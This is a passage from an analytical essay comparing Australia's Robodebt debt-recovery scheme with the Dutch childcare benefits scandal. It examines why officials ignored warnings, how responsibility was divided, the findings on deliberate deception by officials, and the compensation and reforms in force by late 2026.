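The same mechanism does not explain the De Appelbloesem case. The warning of October 2012 reached Frans Weekers, Wiebes's predecessor, intact. He understood it and approved milder terms, but gave them up because of the highest administrative court's ruling, believing that the law left no choice.

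Van der Heijden and Kuipers could reply that this belief was a decision premise, since "the law says" is one of their categories. But then almost any reason an official gives will fit the theory. It therefore describes well how people come to do nothing, but is little help in predicting when they will.

The timing also complicates their emphasis on fraud. Weekers accepted full repayment in February 2013, before the Bulgarian fraud became a political issue that spring, and that case cannot have influenced officials in 2012. An older concern about fraud could have influenced them. *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state* (Fenger and Simonse, 2024) traces a growing focus on fraud in Dutch welfare back to the 1990s.

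### Two failures and no successes

Van der Heijden and Kuipers chose two cases in which officials had failed to act because the pattern would be easy to see there. They argue that this is acceptable when the aim is to develop a theory rather than prove a general cause. That is reasonable, but every large government has goals, specialised units and hierarchies, so we cannot tell how much these features matter without cases in which similar organisations acted on a warning.

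The two cases are also not fully independent, because both are Dutch and involved the same minister. Henk Kamp answered MPs about the De Appelbloesem parents in 2011 and later, as minister, ordered more research after Huizinge. Both problems began before he was involved and continued afterwards, so he is unlikely to be the main cause. Still, two Dutch cases are a narrow basis for a general theory of bureaucracies.

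The testimony is also hard to interpret because witnesses in the childcare hearings spoke between November 2020 and September 2023, when the scandal was already notorious. "Nobody told me" and "I was only carrying out the law" may describe how an official really thought, but someone avoiding blame would say the same things. Van der Heijden and Kuipers acknowledge that deliberate and unintended inaction are hard to tell apart in practice.

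In October 2019 the ministers responsible for the tax authority and Social Affairs decided to replace the all-or-nothing rule, although the two bodies still had their separate roles and hierarchies. MPs, journalists and parents' lawyers had been pressing the ministers for months. The organisation of the ministries may explain why it took so much outside pressure to replace the rule, but it cannot explain the change itself.

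### Savings as the goal in Robodebt

In *Robodebt: When automation fails*, the public administration scholar Donald Moynihan describes a similar narrowing of attention in Australia. He calls it a "clawback logic", in which recovering money that the state thinks it has overpaid takes priority over accuracy and fairness. Human Services measured Robodebt's success by gross savings. Senior officials knew how much the government wanted the money and came to treat the projected savings as targets.

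The belief that the plan should go ahead without new legislation may have been especially important in early 2015. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary supervising the plan, reportedly told Social Services that Scott Morrison wanted this. Morrison denied having said so, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission believed him. It thought Golightly had more likely relied on a general understanding among senior officials, who assumed that a plan needing legislation had little chance because the government did not control the Senate.

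If that is right, officials removed the legal obstacle from the proposal to satisfy a wish that Morrison had never expressed. Their assumption had some basis, because Marise Payne, the other minister involved, had asked what the department could do without legislation.

### The problem of many hands

When several bodies each control one part of a policy, each can do its part without anyone having to answer for the result. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. It makes blame hard to assign afterwards, and it can also stop people from acting at the time, because everyone can reasonably expect someone else to act.

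Responsibility for Robodebt was divided from the start. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme noted that Human Services designed the scheme but the Minister for Social Services put it forward. According to the Goulburn Post, the commission found that a "chasm" had opened between the two departments, and that confusion over which was responsible helped the scheme begin and continue. Human Services received the complaints and tribunal rulings, while Social Services had the 2014 legal advice.

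Ball's *Efficiency isn't enough* calls the result "strategic ignorance", because dividing responsibility let each department avoid knowing something awkward. The term fits the assurance that Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, gave the Ombudsman in 2017 without asking about legal advice. But Human Services was not ignorant, because it had received the objection in writing in January 2015.

The approval process also encouraged people to rely on one another. Ministers treated a budget proposal as a guarantee from department heads that their experts had settled any problems. The two Australian inquiries disagree about what would have happened if Morrison had asked why legislation was no longer needed. The Royal Commission thought Serena Wilson would have told him that Human Services had apparently dropped averaging. That answer would have exposed the contradiction, since the savings depended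 on averaging.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered a longer, hypothetical chain of questions, in which Morrison asked Pratt, Pratt asked Wilson, and Wilson asked Murray Kimber, one of her managers. It concluded that by then Kimber and his colleague Paul McBride must have known that the plan still used averaging. They had come to accept Human Services' view that this was no different in principle from the old practice. Morrison would probably have heard that Social Services now understood the scheme better and was satisfied.

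Nobody can know which version is right, but the second shows how little a question may achieve when each person passes it to the next. Mulgan (2024) writes in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* that, in the later years, officials did not warn ministers that the scheme faced legal objections, which allowed ministers to go on saying it was sound.

Dutch responsibilities were just as divided. Social Affairs wrote the childcare legislation, the tax authority applied it, and the finance ministry supervised the tax authority from a distance. When Social Affairs refused to change the rule, tax officials concluded that lawmakers wanted it kept and stopped pressing. Even the Council of State had two roles. The 2024 inquiry listed the Council among the bodies that had pointed out problems with the benefits legislation, but the Council, as a court, had approved the all-or-nothing approach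 for years, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

### Could one pair of hands have stopped it?

Even though responsibility was divided, someone still had the power to act. The state advocate had recommended partial repayments in 2009, and the Council of State eventually ruled that the existing law allowed them. On that reading of the law, the tax authority could have adopted a milder approach before the courts endorsed the strict one, without waiting for Social Affairs.

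In Australia, Human Services could have asked employers for the missing pay records or stopped using averages. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme would probably have ended if the minister Christian Porter had promptly asked for advice on its legal basis in early 2017 (The New Daily, 2023). That conclusion is hypothetical, and Porter's department did produce favourable advice that January. But the department would have found it harder to answer a minister's request with the new advice alone, because it also held the earlier advice.

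The gap between the departments was probably not the main obstacle, because an obstacle remained within Social Services after Kathryn Campbell moved from Human Services to run it in September 2017. Her experience of both departments should have helped to close the gap, but her staff at Social Services still left the adverse draft advice of August 2018 unfinished.

### Why stopping became more expensive

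Path dependence means that earlier choices make alternatives more expensive or harder to adopt later, so people may keep to a course they would not choose if they were starting again. Escalation of commitment is people's tendency to put more into a failing course because of what they have already invested in it, including their reputations. It mainly affects the people who backed the policy, whereas path dependence can hold back anyone who takes it over.

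Several costs of stopping grew over time or became fixed in budgets and case law:

| Cost of stopping | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Promised savings | The government had already counted them in its budget | The benefits office had to save €25 million a year |
| Money already recovered | Human Services could present it as proof of success | It helped justify the extra checks |
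| Past debts | Admitting the error meant refunding people | Officials worried about having to compensate many other parents |
| Earlier rulings | Few, and mostly private; officials cited the Ombudsman's report instead | The highest administrative court had upheld the repayment rule |

The 2015 budget gave Human Services A$204.9 million over five years to detect fraud and non-compliance, and the government expected net savings of A$1.5 billion over four years, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt, algorithmic accountability and the law of averages*. The government later extended the scheme and raised the savings target. Anyone who proposed stopping it would have had to explain how to replace the expected savings.

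The scheme achieved less than 9% of the savings in the budget. Its net cost to the government was about A$565 million, the minister Bill Shorten said in a press conference published by the Department of Social Services. This figure includes the cost of winding the scheme back, so it does not show that Robodebt lost money every year it ran. Officials at the time had a more favourable figure, as Human Services had reported collecting about A$865 million by the end of 2018.

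Admitting the mistake also became more expensive over time. By late January 2017, the online system had raised debts based on averages against fewer than a quarter of the people who eventually had them. Stopping then would have spared most of the others and left the government with far fewer people to refund. It is harder to show that the growing bill deterred officials from admitting the mistake, because they seldom recorded a fear of refunds as their reason for continuing.

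The evidence is better for the Dutch case, where the government was cautious about compensating the CAF 11 parents in 2019 because it feared having to pay many others. The savings target had a similar effect on people who did not benefit from it. A senior tax official testified that the supervising ministries had come to expect the revenue from fraud detection, and that this had become a burden.

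### Commitment to the scheme, and what happened when people changed

Some officials and ministers behaved as escalation of commitment would predict. *Managing unintended consequences of algorithmic decision-making* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2023) describes those in charge of Robodebt as showing "unshakeable commitment" to it. In January 2017, amid the public controversy, Alan Tudge said that the system was working and would continue. That year, a Senate committee called for the system's immediate suspension. Human Services instead released two improved versions between April 2017 and October 2018, with clearer letters and more telephone staff. Both versions still used averaging and required people to disprove their debts.

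These improvements helped recipients, which made them easy to defend. The department could cite them whenever critics complained, and they increased its investment in the same method.

Personal commitment was probably not the main reason these schemes continued, because they also continued under newcomers who had no stake in them. Renée Leon, who took over Human Services from Campbell, asked whether the department had made an error, but Robodebt ran until late 2019. New ministers did not end it either. In the Netherlands, the repayment rule stayed in place under three successive junior finance ministers, Weekers, Wiebes and Menno Snel, although Weekers and Wiebes favoured something milder.

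The failure of so many successors to change course suggests that personal pride was not the main obstacle, but turnover is an imperfect test of this. The same parties governed Australia throughout Robodebt, and Mark Rutte was the Dutch prime minister from before De Appelbloesem became an issue until after the rule ended. Ministers may have felt bound to defend their government's record even when they had not made the original decision. Newcomers also depended on briefings from staff who had worked on the policy for years. Leon, for example, put her question to the chief counsel, who had already read the case against averaging.

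### Systems that staff could not explain

Two studies give the technology a larger role. One, *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2022), treats Robodebt as a case in which automated decisions harmed both the public and the agency's own staff. It uses systems thinking, which looks at how the parts of an organisation affect one another over time, to model how such a programme begins, how an organisation sustains it and how it loses legitimacy.

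Their 2023 account of the same case shows how these effects could build on one another. Human Services automated the checks to save labour and steered people towards its website. The website was hard to use, so people telephoned or came in person, and the department had too few staff to help them. Even its employees could not always explain how the system had calculated a debt. The department hired temporary staff and trained employees to deal with aggressive customers. This eased the pressure but did not change the calculation that had caused it.

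The final stage, losing legitimacy, is a useful way to think about the delay. Evidence of errors was available by the end of 2016, but the government could still call the scheme legitimate until it faced a court case it expected to lose. The 2023 account overstates how one-sided this contest was. It says the tribunal consistently ruled for recipients, but in fact some members accepted averaging, which gave Human Services an excuse to carry on.

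The 2022 study also appeared before the Royal Commission held its hearings, so it could not take into account the private legal advice or the false assurances that officials had given one another. Because its model was built from the public record, the study was likely to give more weight to systemic causes and less to deceit.

Peeters and Widlak (2023) study the Dutch scandal in *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy*. They use "infrastructure-level bureaucracy" to mean one in which agencies exchange data and analyse it with algorithms, so that much of a decision depends on systems shared within and between organisations. An agency may then not understand the reasoning behind its own decisions, and people lose benefits and face burdens that officials may be unable to explain.

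The Dutch risk model fits this description because staff received a list of applications without knowing why the model had selected them. Robodebt fits it in another way, because the tax office collected annual income figures for its own purposes and Human Services used them to determine people's fortnightly income, which annual figures could not show.

The theory is less helpful in explaining the all-or-nothing rule. Tax officials understood why a parent who was €500 short owed the whole year's benefit, and some tried to change the rule. Shared data can explain how a bad decision gets made and why the employee at the counter cannot correct it, but not why managers who had read Sandra Palmen's memo rejected her advice.

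### Structure and intent

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by deliberately misleading others. It cleared the other four people referred to it. The findings against Withnell and Wilson are a problem for any theory that treats the failure as unintended. Van der Heijden and Kuipers warn that looking for culprits can obscure how inaction arises inadvertently, but a theory of inadvertent inaction can also make a deliberate lie look like an organisational problem.

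The investigation attributed Withnell's conduct partly to a rushed timetable, unreasonable pressure from Golightly, and a compliance branch that knew very little social security law and had not properly involved the department's lawyers. Withnell said he had been exhausted. Deputy Commissioner Kilgour concluded that he had most likely given up insisting on integrity "in favour of a quieter life". She thought the circumstances might lessen his moral culpability but did not excuse him.

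Those pressures help explain why somebody might lie, but not why one person lied and another didn't. Andrew Whitecross faced the same deadline in January 2015 and told Human Services what was wrong with the plan, though he later softened his wording. The contrast is sharper in February 2017, when Wilson misled the Ombudsman after her own staff, who worked in the same department under the same goals and reporting lines, had drafted an honest reply to him.

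The PwC report also fits poorly with the idea that hierarchies filter out bad news, because the bad news had reached the top and the department was hiding it from the public. The Royal Commission had blamed Campbell for the decision not to take delivery of the report, but the later investigation found it more likely that Golightly had made that decision without her. It concluded that the motive was fear that a leak or a freedom of information request would damage the department's reputation. PwC had already set out the same failings in a presentation for the minister, which Cabinet secrecy protected.

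The two proven deceptions succeeded partly because other people were willing to be reassured. Withnell's lie deceived Kimber and McBride for less than a month, if the investigation is right about what they knew when Cabinet's committee approved the plan. It seems to have worked longer on Wilson, who was more senior and might have objected. In 2017 the Ombudsman's office had the missing advice within a week and could have checked the explanation that came with it.

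For this reason, honest conduct by these two officials might not have been enough. Kilgour thought that with competent independent legal advice before its decision, Cabinet would very likely not have approved the scheme without new legislation. Such advice would have protected the government from both Withnell's deception and the mistake of colleagues who sincerely believed averaging was lawful.

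The four clearances do not show that the rest of the failure was innocent. The investigation covered only whether six people's conduct in particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 was corrupt under a specific law. Golightly was not one of the six. Kilgour agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of serious maladministration, which is not necessarily corruption. Ball uses the term "administrative evil" for harm done by people who meet their organisation's expectations and take no responsibility for the results. The term fits officials who left legal advice in draft better than it fits someone who knows that a statement is false.

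There is less evidence about intent in the Dutch case, partly because parliament did not ask its 2020 committee to investigate lower-ranking officials. For example, no one has traced the source of the July 2015 claim that Wiebes no longer saw milder repayments as a priority. The claim may have come from a misunderstood conversation, or from someone who wanted the idea dropped.

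## Redress, sanctions and reform after the systems stopped

### What the Australian government paid

In 2020 the Australian government reduced the old Robodebt debts to zero and promised to refund what people had already paid. Compensation for years of hardship came separately, through a class action launched by Katherine Prygodicz of Sydney, whom the government had twice chased for more than A$14,000, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

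The government settled that case for A$112 million in 2021. The claimants' lawyers successfully appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and on 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further A$548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that A$475 million of this will go to about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. About 433,000 people had debts based on averaging, so most of them will probably get nothing from the new settlement.

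| Component | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds of money people had paid | A$751 million |
| Debts cancelled before anyone paid them | About A$1,012 million |
| 2021 settlement | A$112 million |
| 2026 settlement, including costs | A$548.5 million |
| Total | About A$2,424 million |

SBS News puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that is money the government had no right to, and less than A$600 million is compensation for harm. The total seems to exclude the A$565 million net cost of running the scheme and winding it up.

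Compensation could have reduced the benefits of people still receiving them, because a lump sum can count as income. Parliament prevented this with an act that received royal assent on 18 September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The government also promised to make the compensation tax-free. AAP reported that people should receive it before the end of 2026, seven years after the scheme stopped.

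### Two corruption findings and no prosecutions

The Royal Commission named the people it was referring for investigation in a sealed chapter of its July 2023 report. The government released the chapter in March 2026, the same week the corruption findings came out. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), the chapter also recommended investigations by the federal police, a legal professional body, department heads and the Australian Public Service Commission. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland told parliament that all of these investigations had finished.

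The National Anti-Corruption Commission began investigating the six people in April 2025, 21 months after they were referred to it. A deputy commissioner led the investigation because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Investigators heard from more than 40 witnesses. They found that Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and they cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison and Kathryn Campbell. They referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions could not have been used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence.

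Separately, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 people, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct. *Robodebt and the limits of learning* (Casey and Maley, 2025) reports that Campbell was among the 12. This is consistent with the corruption investigators clearing her, because an official can breach the code without being corrupt.

Disciplinary action also has less force against people who have left the public service. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended changing the law to make clear that the public service commissioner could investigate former agency heads, and to allow disciplinary declarations against former staff.

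Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, told AAP that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising". In 2017 Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. The corruption findings are serious for the two officials' reputations, but they came nine years after Wilson misled the Ombudsman and eleven years after Withnell misled Social Services. Sanctions this slow are unlikely to deter officials facing an imminent budget deadline.

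### Which Australian reforms are in force

In November 2023 the government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, some of them only in principle, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported. It rejected the repeal of the special secrecy rule for Cabinet documents. Several of the accepted recommendations dealt directly with how warnings had been lost or ignored:

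| Reform | Failure it addresses | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget proposals must state whether they need new legislation and include the legal advice | Cabinet never heard the legal objection | In force |
| Agencies must finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why not | Social Services left the 2018 advice in draft | Accepted in 2023, but unclear whether both agencies apply it |
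| The tribunal publishes important first-level rulings | Terry Carney's rulings stayed private | The tribunal can publish them but does so sparingly |
| Officials have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman | Social Services misled the 2017 investigation | In force since 15 February 2025 |
| A common legal framework governs automated decisions | People could not see how the department had calculated their debts | Still under consultation |
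| A public body audits automated decisions | No outside body had the job of checking the system | Not established |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations of its own because it thought the new budget rules and the changes to Ombudsman investigations should be enough to prevent similar corruption. The budget rules would make it harder to hide legal advice from Cabinet. But Withnell misled Social Services about what the system would do and whether it needed legislation. If lawyers receive a false description of a proposal, their advice may not apply to the actual scheme.

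The three-month limit on draft advice would have required a decision about the Clayton Utz draft by mid-November 2018, a year before Robodebt ended. Social Services could still have left the advice unfinished and continued the scheme. But an official would have had to record a reason under their own name, and later readers of the file would have seen that the department had received a serious warning.

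The recommendation covers only Social Services and Services Australia. The employment department, which was responsible for the unlawful payment cancellations, took about six months to finalise its draft advice of March 2024. A rule for all departments would have been more useful.

Casey and Maley found that the old tribunal, in its response to the Royal Commission, had argued against publishing its first-level decisions and for finding other ways to achieve the benefits of publication.

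Agency heads and their staff have a new duty to assist the Ombudsman, and the same law gives the Ombudsman more access to agency records (Parliament of Australia, *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024*, 2024). People who withhold reasonable assistance may commit an offence, according to Wong's *Stronger watchdog powers to prevent robodebt repeat*.

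This makes it riskier for officials to keep quiet about adverse legal advice, as three did in January 2017. But an Ombudsman must also be willing to challenge a department's account, which the office failed to do that year.

### The missing law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission asked the government only to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It wanted people to have a clear way to challenge such decisions, and it wanted agencies to explain them in plain language and let independent experts examine their rules. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government again gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework in July 2026.

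On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to carry out both recommendations. It would require agencies to assess the risks of automated decisions and explain them to the people affected, and would generally bar agencies from automating decisions that require discretion (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still working on its own safeguards.

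One smaller change in the meantime is OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), in which the office that drafts federal legislation tells departments that a computer needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under an act. Departments must therefore think about automation before they ask for a new law. But the guidance covers the drafting of new laws, so it provides no audit of the systems agencies already use.

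Those systems remain hard for outsiders to examine. In January 2026 the information commissioner's office published a review of websites run by 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions. According to iTnews, four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none published its policies.

Meanwhile, automation has spread to Australia's aged care system, where a computer tool has determined how much funding older people qualify for since November 2025. Human assessors cannot override it. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review when iTnews reported on the tool in July. By then the Senate had passed a bill to let assessors override the result, but the lower house had not.

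A bill to reform disability support, as introduced, would also have let computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgement. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that Parliament passed the bill in August amid a dispute about automation. The government was therefore extending automated decisions in welfare before it had settled the general safeguards.

### What agency heads told their staff

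The Royal Commission attributed much of Robodebt to senior officials who were too eager to give ministers what they wanted. New procedures cannot easily change that eagerness, so Casey and Maley studied whether public service leaders had discussed the problem with their staff.

All 113 federal agencies with public service staff received freedom of information requests for internal messages about Robodebt from July to December 2023. Three agencies were exempt. Sixty of the other 110 had sent or presented something of their own about Robodebt, and 50 had not. Those 50 employed more than 45,000 people, over a quarter of the public service.

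Those employees did receive two letters that the country's most senior officials sent to all 180,000 public servants. Casey and Maley counted an agency as silent if it only forwarded such material. They thought the letters were too vague to teach staff much. For example, the July letter did not mention mistakes, failures or harm, but five of its 21 sentences were about investigations of individuals.

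| Type of agency | Responding agencies | Sent their own message | Discussed culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| Other agencies that are legally part of the government | 65 | 36 | 19 |
| Legally separate agencies | 29 | 11 | 3 |

The only departments that sent nothing of their own were Defence, Home Affairs and the infrastructure department. Some smaller agencies thought the affair had nothing to do with them. The Australian Submarine Agency replied that the request was more relevant to Services Australia. By contrast, the head of the National Library, which had no connection with Robodebt, asked staff whether someone so far from everyday work would really listen to a disturbing allegation.

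Only four departments directly discussed officials' excessive willingness to please ministers. The industry department was the clearest, telling staff that its leaders would back them if they refused to sign anything untrue. At Services Australia, the chief executive apologised to staff, and senior managers held sessions where staff could describe their experiences.

Casey and Maley conclude that the lessons were unlikely to spread far. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that many agency heads issued no written message within six months. Managers may have discussed Robodebt in meetings that left no record, and some leaders may have spoken about it later. Casey worked at Social Services during the scheme, but not on it.

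A department can also speak frankly without having learned. The employment department was among the four that spoke most openly. At a staff session on 14 November 2023, one of its senior executives urged colleagues to ask whether their work was ethical and legal. Two months earlier, lawyers had warned the department that its automated payment cancellations might be unlawful, but it continued them until July 2024.

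### The Dutch compensation scheme

The Dutch cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate the victims of the childcare benefits scandal. It expected several thousand victims, but more than 69,000 parents applied. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that 44,000 received compensation, close to the roughly 42,000 implied by the government's payment figures.

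Parents could go through three stages:

1. A parent whom the recovery agency recognised as a victim received at least €30,000, whatever the actual loss. This flat payment is called the Catshuisregeling, after the prime minister's official residence.
2. Staff then assessed the parent's whole file and increased the payment if the parent was owed more.
3. Parents with further losses could apply for additional damages.

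About 60% of recognised parents received exactly €30,000 after the full assessment, according to government answers published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). Given the overall average of about €40,400, the other 40% must have received about €56,000 on average. The €1.7 billion paid by the end of 2025 covers these first two stages but not additional damages, debt relief or the cost of running the operation.

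The full assessments were not finished until the end of 2025, about five years after the cabinet's decision, and many parents are still waiting for additional damages. In January 2025 an advisory committee recommended reducing this last stage to two routes that use the same standard amounts (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Parents can enter their losses on a government website, MijnHerstel, or tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien.

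Parents can get an offer through the website within a month, whereas SGH takes about three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions. Four out of five parents still choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). After a government office treated them as fraudsters, parents may have good reason to prefer a conversation to another online form.

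SGH was completing about 300 cases a month in September 2026. It needs to complete at least 675 a month for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Sandra Palmen is the junior minister trying to speed this up. In 2017, the benefits office rejected her advice to compensate the CAF 11 parents.

EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government has also postponed its promised review of the files of all children taken into care. Without that review, many families may never learn whether the debts contributed to their child's removal.

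### How a payment meant to be fast caused delay and error

A flat payment saves time because staff do not have to calculate each parent's loss. But a parent who had suffered a small injustice could receive €30,000, while one who just missed the criteria for counting as a victim received nothing. Many people therefore had good reason to apply, and the agency had far more files to assess than it had planned.

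The €30,000 payment also did not replace the full assessment. If 60% of 44,000 parents ended up with this minimum, staff completed about 26,000 assessments that did not raise the amount. Those assessments could still tell parents what had gone wrong in their case, which some will have valued. But parents with larger losses, for whom €30,000 was only a first instalment, had to wait in the same system.

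The errors arose mainly from one criterion for recognising victims. The government treated the tax authority as biased if it had stopped a parent's benefit without first sending a letter giving the parent a chance to respond. The 20,000 or more parents who, according to NRC, were wrongly compensated had qualified under this criterion, but many had received such letters. At €30,000 or more each, these payments would total at least €600 million.

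According to NL Times' summary of the NRC report, officials warned from the start that the tax authority had records of these letters. Successive junior ministers knew about the records but blocked their use. They assumed the records were incomplete or irrelevant, or thought checking them did not suit an operation meant to make amends. The government's audit service examined the records in 2026 and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

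The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings. It replied that nobody could tell how many parents had been wrongly compensated without reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to believe parents who said they had received no letter. NRC's number is based on unnamed sources. The tax authority may also have treated parents unfairly even if it sent them a letter, since they could still lose a whole year's benefit.

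Giving parents the benefit of the doubt was reasonable, because the tax authority had lost their trust and its files were often poor. Ignoring the letter records after officials had pointed them out was harder to justify. The ministry could have checked a sample and then decided whether to keep the generous rule. Instead, senior officials and politicians disregarded internal warnings for years, much as their predecessors had during the scandal, though this time they feared being accused of harshness rather than leniency.

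The consequences were much less severe for the parents involved, who do not have to repay the money. But Hart van Nederland reports that NRC's sources say the mistake delayed help for real victims. The operation also takes staff away from other work. The Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) notes in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) that the finance ministry must repair past mistakes while continuing to collect taxes and pay benefits.

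### What changed in the Netherlands, and what did not

The most important change came in late 2019, when the all-or-nothing rule ended. The benefits office must now keep repayments proportionate and base the benefit on the costs parents actually paid.

The 2020 rulings against SyRI and the risk model's use of nationality covered only those systems. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry called for broader safeguards, including a larger budget for the data protection authority and legal liability for government discrimination.

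That inquiry nevertheless warned that "it could happen again tomorrow", according to the House of Representatives summary. It argued that the patterns behind the scandal were still in place. Parliament had left some faults in the law for almost twenty years, and the government still failed to see how its decisions affected people. The inquiry recommended letting judges test laws against the constitution, making legal aid easier to get, and giving people a right to personal contact with officials.

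It also recommended moving the highest administrative court out of the Council of State, so that the body that advises on new laws would no longer also judge disputes about them. This change alone would not have prevented the court's strict reading of the childcare law, because judges in a separate court could have made the same mistake.

Its most ambitious proposal was to abolish the benefits system. In July 2026 the government still expected to pay about €22 billion in benefits that year to more than six million households, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Childcare benefit is still an advance based on an estimate, so parents whose income rises during the year can end up in debt.
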